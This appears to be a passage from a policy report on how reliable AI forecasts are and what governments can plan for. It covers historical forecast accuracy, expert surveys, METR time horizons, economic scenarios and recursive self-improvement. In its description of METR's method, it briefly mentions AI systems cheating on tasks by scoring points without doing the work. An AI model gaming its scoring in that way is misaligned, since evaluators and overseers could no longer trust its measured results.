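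Forecasters have rarely said how confident they were, even when their forecasts were clear. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Kott and Perconti made this problem worse by rewriting statements of the form "X is possible if research on Z succeeds" as "X will be available by 2020". This removed the forecasters' caveats, so the resulting score cannot show whether their caution was justified.

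Muehlhauser also found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on hand-picked examples, with optimists listing a few forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing a few that failed badly. Scoring a forecaster's complete list is better, but the forecaster may have filled it with easy predictions, and researchers usually have no simple baseline to compare it with, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Many forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their predictions.

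The studies suggest that forecasters have done better with established trends than with new kinds of machine, and that predicting whether a technology would exist has been easier than predicting when. Averaging Albright's 45% and Kott and Perconti's 0.76 would not give the chance that an AI forecast is right.

### Electricity in the factory

Even a correct forecast of a technology may miss how people will use it. The economic historian Paul David examined one example, electrification, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had not yet raised productivity. Edison opened his first central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive capacity in American factories, and about 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity took roughly two more decades to reach half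 of factory drive. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that acceleration statistically to the spread of electric motors.

The design of factory buildings was a major reason for the delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then design light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But an owner with a usable old factory had little reason to tear it down, and few architects or engineers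 had experience with the new design.

An observer in 1900 could reasonably have expected power to become cheaper as generating stations grew. This forecast would have been correct, but it would have missed the larger gain from rearranging the whole factory. If power made up 4% of a factory's costs, for example, halving its price would save only 2%. Some engineers argued for individual motors early on, but it was much harder to know how large the gains would be, or that they would take another twenty years.

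A planner in 1900 could have done something useful without foreseeing the single-storey factory. Training electricians and setting safety standards for wiring would have helped with either arrangement of motors. Similarly, a government today might expect AI to make some kinds of office work much cheaper without knowing how offices will be reorganised around it. That government should be wary of detailed plans that assume offices will work as they do today, but with fewer people.

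### Britain's influenza plan and the year-2000 repairs

Two national plans from recent decades had very different results when the events they were meant for arrived. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, caused by a coronavirus that people without symptoms could spread. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), Britain's response was ineffective because its preparations had not anticipated this kind of transmission.

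The share of infections that happen without symptoms can determine whether isolating the sick is enough to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others, half of them while showing no symptoms. Even if the authorities immediately isolate everyone who falls ill, each case still leads to 1.5 more and the outbreak keeps growing. Stopping it takes other measures, such as mass testing or keeping healthy people apart. If only a fifth of infections happened without symptoms, each case would lead to 0.6 more, and isolating the sick would be enough.

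Mengesha and colleagues simplify when they blame the failure on this one gap, since slow decisions and equipment shortages also did damage. The plan was of some use, because masks and gloves stockpiled for influenza also protect against a coronavirus, although influenza antivirals do not. Britain's planners had rightly put a pandemic at the top of the list and were wrong only about the details of the disease. A nearly correct forecast can still produce a plan that fails if the main measures depend on the part that is wrong. An official review later recommended that the government prepare for a wider range of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI and propose capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do.

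The year-2000 problem was different. To save expensive memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 2000, a program might calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. Everyone knew when the trouble would peak, and engineers could set the clock forward on a test machine to see what broke. They could then store the full year or add a rule for interpreting the two digits, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The job was enormous, and the US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, but most of the work was routine.

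Few important systems failed on 1 January 2000. The fault did cause harm where engineers had missed it. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. But the small number of failures could mean either that the repairs had worked or that the danger had been small. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin have pointed out that countries and small businesses that did much less also had few problems. This comparison is not quite fair, because they often used software that a large supplier had already repaired. The repair plan succeeded, though it may have cost more than necessary.

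Britain also took influenza seriously, so taking a threat seriously does not by itself explain the difference. Engineers preparing for the year 2000 could test their repairs against the exact date change in advance. Britain could rehearse a pandemic only by assuming a particular disease, and if that assumption was wrong, the rehearsal could not reveal it. Organisations preparing for the year 2000 also knew which programs they owned and who had to fix them.

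The Cold War armoured vehicles that Danzig describes fall between the two. When the Pentagon used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, the wrong camouflage was easy to correct, but the Abrams tank's heavy fuel consumption was a much bigger problem where there was little infrastructure to deliver fuel. A useful question about any plan is which of its mistakes could be corrected after the event begins.

Some preparation for AI resembles the year-2000 repairs. A known flaw in a hospital's software needs fixing regardless of which AI system might help an attacker exploit it, and technicians can test the fix today. Planning for a loss of control over an AI system is closer to planning for a pandemic, because planners have to guess how the system would behave.

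### Whether AI is too different to compare

The obvious objection is that none of this history applies to AI, because electric motors did not design better electric motors and no earlier invention could take over most mental work. If AI can help firms adopt it, as Aschenbrenner expects, the forty years that factories needed to adopt electric motors are very weak evidence of how long offices will need for AI. The hit rates of past forecasts do not carry over either, since those forecasts were about technologies such as lasers, satellites and tanks.

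This is largely right as an argument against applying numbers from the past to AI. It is less convincing as an argument against the findings about forecasters, because the people now predicting AI are not a new kind of forecaster. They may still be overconfident or drawn to their field by optimism, and they still lack most of the feedback from which experts learn. Some shorter-range predictions, such as those in *AI 2027*, can now be checked, but these cover only the early steps of the transition.

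Whether AI really is different also depends on whether AGI requires new ideas, and history cannot settle that dispute. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a great deal of work and money, from progress by "insight", which takes a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann Hypothesis. If developers can reach AGI by adding computing power to present methods, the remaining work is mostly grind, and the good record of computing forecasts is encouraging. If LeCun is right that they need a different architecture, that record is nearly irrelevant.

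The objection also doesn't justify building a plan around one expected event. Factory owners who misjudged electricity had decades to rebuild. If AI spreads much faster than electricity did, a government that has prepared for the wrong kind of AI will have less time to notice its mistake and change its plan.

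## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Unlike most earlier forecasters, people who forecast AI today usually say how confident they are, because researchers ask them for probabilities. Some answer a one-off survey, some sit on a panel that sends them new questions every month, and others post forecasts on a public website. Their central estimates of when machines will match or outdo people range from the 2030s to the end of the century. Much of that variation comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

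### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team writes to everyone it can reach who has published at leading AI venues, which were two conferences at first and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. The team pays people to respond and keeps the invitation vague. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those invited.

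The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A random draw decides whether they receive the probabilities and fill in the years, or the reverse. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

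One such choice is to average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may differ from the one a typical respondent would give. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 100%, 40% and 40%. The average is 60%, so the combined curve passes 50% before 2047, even though two of the three think the machines will probably arrive later.

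AI Impacts also asks some respondents when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50% for each question.

| Survey round | Machines better and cheaper at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round and put full automation 122 years away. AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

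The first date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier by twelve years in the fourteen months before the 2023 round, during which ChatGPT launched. The date for full automation moved later by about 26 years before it began to move earlier.

The usual complaint about these surveys is their low response rates. A reader replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This is a good reply about risk but a weaker one about dates. For dates, the clearest known bias suggests that a perfect sample would give a slightly earlier year, because people who took their first degree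 in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. The latest sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

### A gap of 69 years between two wordings

In the 2023 round, the forecast was that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The later date was not meant to include time for firms to install the machines, because respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", according to the question printed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Sarma and colleagues nevertheless read it as including that time, and describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

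Taken literally, the dates are in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap.

The order of the questions may partly explain why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for machines that can do "every task". Before giving a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may well be more cautious than someone asked about tasks in the abstract. AI Impacts does not claim to know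 the cause of the gap, which has appeared since the first round.

Neither answer is clearly better considered. A minister in 2026 would think there were about 21 years left after reading only the first, or 90 after reading only the second. Averaging the two inconsistent answers would not help, since nobody believes the result.

Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Definitions also vary between surveys. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) set a much lower bar than every task. It asked about machines that perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

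Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so about two thirds expected it to exist by 2031. The sample is too small for the exact shares to mean much, but if researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, they are unlikely to agree on its arrival date.

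### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, because a survey that draws new respondents each time cannot show who changed their mind. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

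The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of AGI collected in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

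Newspapers could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the condition that the event happens at all. Multiplying the 80% chance that it ever happens by the 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

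The panellists were also forecasting each other's opinions. This lets the institute settle the question without a test for AGI, but such answers are easy to misreport. Every member could expect 30% of the panel to choose a certain description of the future without any of them thinking that future 30% likely. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised its report on an earlier wave after readers found an error involving a question of this type.

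The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave an earlier date, 2042, for a seemingly harder achievement, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. They also answered sixteen months before the panel. The difference must come from the people, the wording or the method, but the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to the uncertainty each expert expresses. If "variation" means statistical variance, it would halve if all the experts adopted the same central estimate. The standard deviation, which is measured in years for questions about dates, would fall by only about 29%, because 1/√2 is about 0.71.

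Metaculus is a website where anyone can register, make a forecast and revise it at any time, and it publishes a combined forecast that updates as they do. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for its AGI questions fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even where the definition included robotics. Users choose which questions to answer, so it is unknown what population they represent. Individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later, but surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power have all moved earlier overall. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It probably adds less than the number of methods suggests, since everyone was reacting to the same few years of AI releases.

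### How the forecasters have scored

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related developments. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the forecasters went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons. Some of their AI questions have now resolved, and one question that the expert panel answered in 2026 has nearly resolved.

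| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did so in July 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026, in human working time | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Both errors were underestimates. On the squared-error score described earlier, where 0 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% earns 0.25, the superforecasters' answer on the Olympiad scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84. After four months of argument, both groups were confident of the wrong answer. The experts were less wrong, although one might have suspected them of enthusiasm for their own field.

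One miss doesn't prove that a group is badly calibrated. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. The tournament had 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute (2025) singled out this result as especially surprising. Picking the surprising results from a long list makes the forecasters look worse than they were.

The panel's forecast is harder to attribute to bad luck, though its outcome is not yet settled. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could handle tasks of 1.5 hours. The panel expected this figure to a little more than double by the end of the year. 18 days later, before the survey closed, METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that had already doubled it. The experts' median will be right only if the best result improves by no more than about a tenth in the rest of the year.

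Earlier forecasters overestimated AI progress, and all 15 dated predictions that had come due by 2012 were too early. A few recent results are too little evidence to conclude that experts always underestimate AI, or to correct their dates by a fixed number of years. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Why good short-range forecasts would not be enough

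A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If the panel's next hundred forecasts, all for 2027, turn out to be perfectly calibrated, how much more should one trust its date for AGI?

Accuracy on short-term questions is probably weak evidence of accuracy about when AGI will arrive. Two forecasters might both expect steady progress until 2030, but one thinks it will then continue and the other thinks present methods will reach their limit. They would give identical forecasts for 2027 and earn identical scores, even though one expects AGI by 2050 and the other does not. Asking them more questions about 2027 would not show who is right, because they disagree only about what happens after 2030.

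The hundred questions would also provide less evidence than they seem to. If a new training method works unexpectedly well, AI will exceed the forecasts in mathematics, programming and medicine at the same time. With *n* questions and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the average error is about as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. For a hundred questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three, so the panel might have done well that year by luck.

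Small errors in a forecast growth rate also compound. If a forecaster expects some measure of AI to rise by 50% a year and it rises by 60%, the forecast is only 6% too low after one year and might be judged a success. After twenty years the true value is 3.6 times the forecast. Tetlock's nuclear and border forecasts also lost accuracy with time, even though they concerned fairly slow changes.

If experts misjudge AI progress over the next eight months, any long-range date they reached by extending the same expectations is suspect. But a forecaster who expects AGI to need an entirely different method has less reason to revise their date, since faster progress with present methods may not bring that method closer.

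### Using the spread and the direction

Even if the central date is unreliable, a planner can still use the range around it. Suppose that a measure, like the one in the earlier example, is worth taking only if AGI has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving while it is in force. On the panel's figures, a measure that lasts until 2039 fails this test, at 20%, and one that lasts until 2050 passes, at 40%. On the AI Impacts forecast, a measure that lasts until 2042 would pass. A government can prefer measures that last, or that it can renew easily, without deciding which group is right.

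The early part of the range matters most for preparations that take years. If training enough safety inspectors takes ten years, a government that wants them by 2039 has to start by 2029, even though the panel thinks AGI will probably come later. The late part matters too, because the panel's figures imply a 40% chance of no AGI by 2065, which is a strong reason to keep medical schools open.

Changes in individual panellists' answers are also informative. The institute asked panellists in 2025 and again in 2026 how large AI's effect would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 74% changed their answer by no more than one level, 15% raised it by more than that, and 11% lowered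 it by more than that. The averages rose a little because large increases were slightly more common than large decreases.

Past revisions to survey forecasts are a poor basis for a new date. Between the last two AI Impacts rounds, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years earlier in fourteen months. If it kept moving at that pace, the forecast date and the current date would coincide in about 2028. But a researcher who expects to revise their forecast to 2028 should already be forecasting 2028. The revisions are still a good reason to choose plans that a government can bring forward at short notice.

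Surveys can also find agreement about what to do among people who disagree about what will happen. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, researchers split almost evenly over how fast AI should develop over the next five years: 34% wanted a faster pace, 29% the same pace and 34% a slower one. Yet 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. These estimates are guesses about an unprecedented event, but support for safety research doesn't depend on their accuracy.

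Surveys are published slowly, which limits their use in an adaptive plan. If a government had promised to review its policy once researchers' median date fell below 2045, it would have learned of the change 21 months after it happened. A monthly panel is quicker, but the 2026 forecast of task length was out of date before the institute had finished collecting the answers.

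## Measured trends and economic models

Surveys record what people believe about the future of AI. Researchers can also measure what AI systems do today and extend the trend, or build an economic model and calculate how a given amount of AI would change output, wages and employment.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR has estimated it for models going back to 2019. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

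1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, in which the system scores points without doing the task.
4. Analysts fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve relates the chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of task length. This is equivalent to *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *t* is the task length, *H* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half) and *b* is a positive number that determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

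A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and AI is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks fell into each group could use such a system far more safely.

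Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so planners can no longer rely on the best-known measure of AI progress to track further gains.

### Extending the trend

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave the horizon's doubling time as 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it takes *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*T*/12) days to grow from 12 hours to *T* hours. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4. The table counts from early February 2026.

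| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

These dates are calculated by extending the trend and are not METR forecasts. Changing the trend's starting year moves the 2,000-hour date by more than two years. An error in the starting value matters much less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 20% shorter, each date would be one to two months later. METR could not confirm any of these milestones with its present tasks, because the milestones are all far above 16 hours.

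The trend may also change. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, uses a large share of developers' computing power. A developer can quickly multiply the computing power it gives to a method that uses 1% of its total, but not to one that already uses half. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. However, a curve that later levels off also looks exponential at first, so the data cannot show when growth might stop.

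Even if the trend continues, a 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a year of someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of past work. METR therefore compares its human times with those of a new hire or freelance contractor, who would take longer than a colleague familiar with the project. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

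Reliability is another large gap. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, about a fifth of the 50% figure. Fitting METR's type of curve to both points and extending it to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about four minutes. METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. Still, a system that completes two-day tasks half the time may be far from reliable enough for a bank to leave unsupervised.

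### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests in its Capabilities Index. A single test soon stops being informative because the best models score close to the maximum. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often reach this point within two years of release.

Epoch gives each AI model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*. The expected score is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*k*(*C* − *D*)</sup>), so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. For example, it can compare an old model that took only an easy test with a new model that took only a hard one, if a third model took both.

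On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra is slightly above that line, which is weak evidence of a recent acceleration.

The index covers more subjects than METR's tasks, but its points have no practical meaning of their own. A working month is a recognisable amount of work, whereas nobody knows what score would correspond to AGI, or whether going from 150 to 160 matters as much to an employer as going from 160 to 170. Forecasters who extend the line to 200 would still need to argue separately for what a model with that score could do.

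### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Neither trend includes adoption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines assumptions about capability and adoption to calculate effects on the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that sells Claude, published the paper. The five economists who wrote it say that the views are their own, and they used Claude as a research and writing assistant.

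One economic model represents the economy as a collection of tasks. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an "instance" of it. AI can help a worker with an instance or complete it alone.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
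| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each such instance | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first step is to calculate the gain in productivity, which for small changes is roughly 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*. Here 0.6 is the share of income that goes to workers, *m* and *d* are the first two inputs, and *a* is the natural logarithm of the productivity ratio. In the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. Firms also invest in more computers and other equipment, so GDP rises by more than productivity does.

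The next step is to work out who receives the gains. When AI takes over a task, the wages that employers used to pay for it go to the owners of the machines, even if automation saves little money. Workers regain some of this income when new tasks for people appear. If investors cannot supply enough capital at the old price, capital owners earn a higher return and wages rise less.

The last step is the search for new jobs. Korinek and colleagues separate cognitive workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62% of employment, from everyone else. AI reduces demand for cognitive workers. Their wages adjust slowly, each year closing about half the gap to the level that would employ everyone, so employers lay people off. Switching groups takes time, as it would for a displaced software engineer who wanted to become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, Korinek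 and colleagues assume that people searching outside their own group are less than a quarter as effective as in normal times.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above its path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
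| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is nearly unchanged because their share of GDP is 45% instead of about 60%. The owners of capital receive essentially all the extra output. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while other workers earn 33.6% more because their labour has become scarce. A government that relies on taxing wages would then have trouble sharing the gains.

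The three futures differ much more than their inputs do. Each of the first three inputs to the productivity formula (with the gain in logarithms) is between 2.5 and 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Because the formula multiplies these inputs, the resulting productivity gain is about 20 times as large. Moderate disagreements about capability, adoption and usefulness can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about the economy.

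Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read an early draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. Others regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, or thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. The paper's calculations leave out advanced robots, recessions, government responses and catastrophes.

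More than one reviewer also thought the economists might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the economists' equations, a richer economy spends more on research, but research does not make AI better. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the assumed inputs, and Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI to improve itself.

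### What would make AI research speed itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study what Korinek and colleagues take as given. The lead author works at METR, which supported the research. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

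Cunningham and colleagues show that Good's intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow even if AI did all the research. Progress could still slow if each new idea were harder to find than the last.

Better AI increases effective research effort, more effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms improve AI. The strength of each link in this feedback loop is its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

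Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by 0.5%, that a 1% rise in effort eventually improves algorithms by 1.2%, and that 1% better algorithms make AI 1% better. The product of these effects is 0.6, so an initial improvement of 1% leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The feedback makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be with outside inputs alone, but progress still slows if those inputs stop growing. If the product were 1.1, each round of improvement would be larger than the one before.

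Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop sustains itself if one more point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the other links stay constant, the product is 9/15, or 0.6, as in the example. The loop could therefore still be below the threshold even though METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

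The margin between the two numbers is much less certain than it looks. The 9% relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and METR's trial with programmers gave good reason to distrust such reports. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve across the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. The calculation uses a logarithmic scale, on which the second rate is 1.8 times the first. A correction of that size could raise 0.6 above 1 or reduce it to about 0.33. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the effect of better AI on research has been growing.

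Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop. AI agents might lack the judgement to choose good research questions or the computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far research labour can replace computing power in experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

AI may also improve only part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, cutting one of them to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) describes the early training of a large model as one of the harder steps for AI agents to improve, because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. Agents can test changes to prompts and to the software around a model much more cheaply.

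*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the danger point differently, by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In this model, improvements can start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and rapid progress can also occur without compounding. A government that waited for visibly faster progress might therefore act too late, or react to what is only a boom in spending on computer chips.

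The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the most extreme outcome, infinite growth in finite time, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Infinite growth requires the time to produce each new generation of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every generation took at least three months, at most eight could appear in two years, however large each improvement was. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so Ord's argument is only limited reassurance for planners.

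In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company writes that it is "not there yet" on full self-improvement, which may never happen.

### Adoption so far

AI has so far taken over little of the economy's work. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 imply that people use AI for 14% of tasks, and 10% of the time they do those tasks, which comes to about 1.4% of all work. They based the 10% partly on a US Census Bureau survey from late 2025, in which 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. They chose a lower value because a firm that uses AI may do so for only a few tasks, and not every time.

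The 14% is also uncertain, since it comes from records of how people use Claude. Korinek and colleagues call it conservative, because assistance gets half weight and tasks with little use are excluded.

By their definitions, AI would do 4% of all work in 2030 in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. To reach these levels from 1.4%, the share would have to double on average every 28, 14 or 9.5 months respectively. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the Census figure for firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that growth continued, the share of firms would double in about 28 months, the pace of the modest scenario. But the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work they give it. A law firm counts as one firm whether it checks one contract in fifty with AI or nearly all of them.

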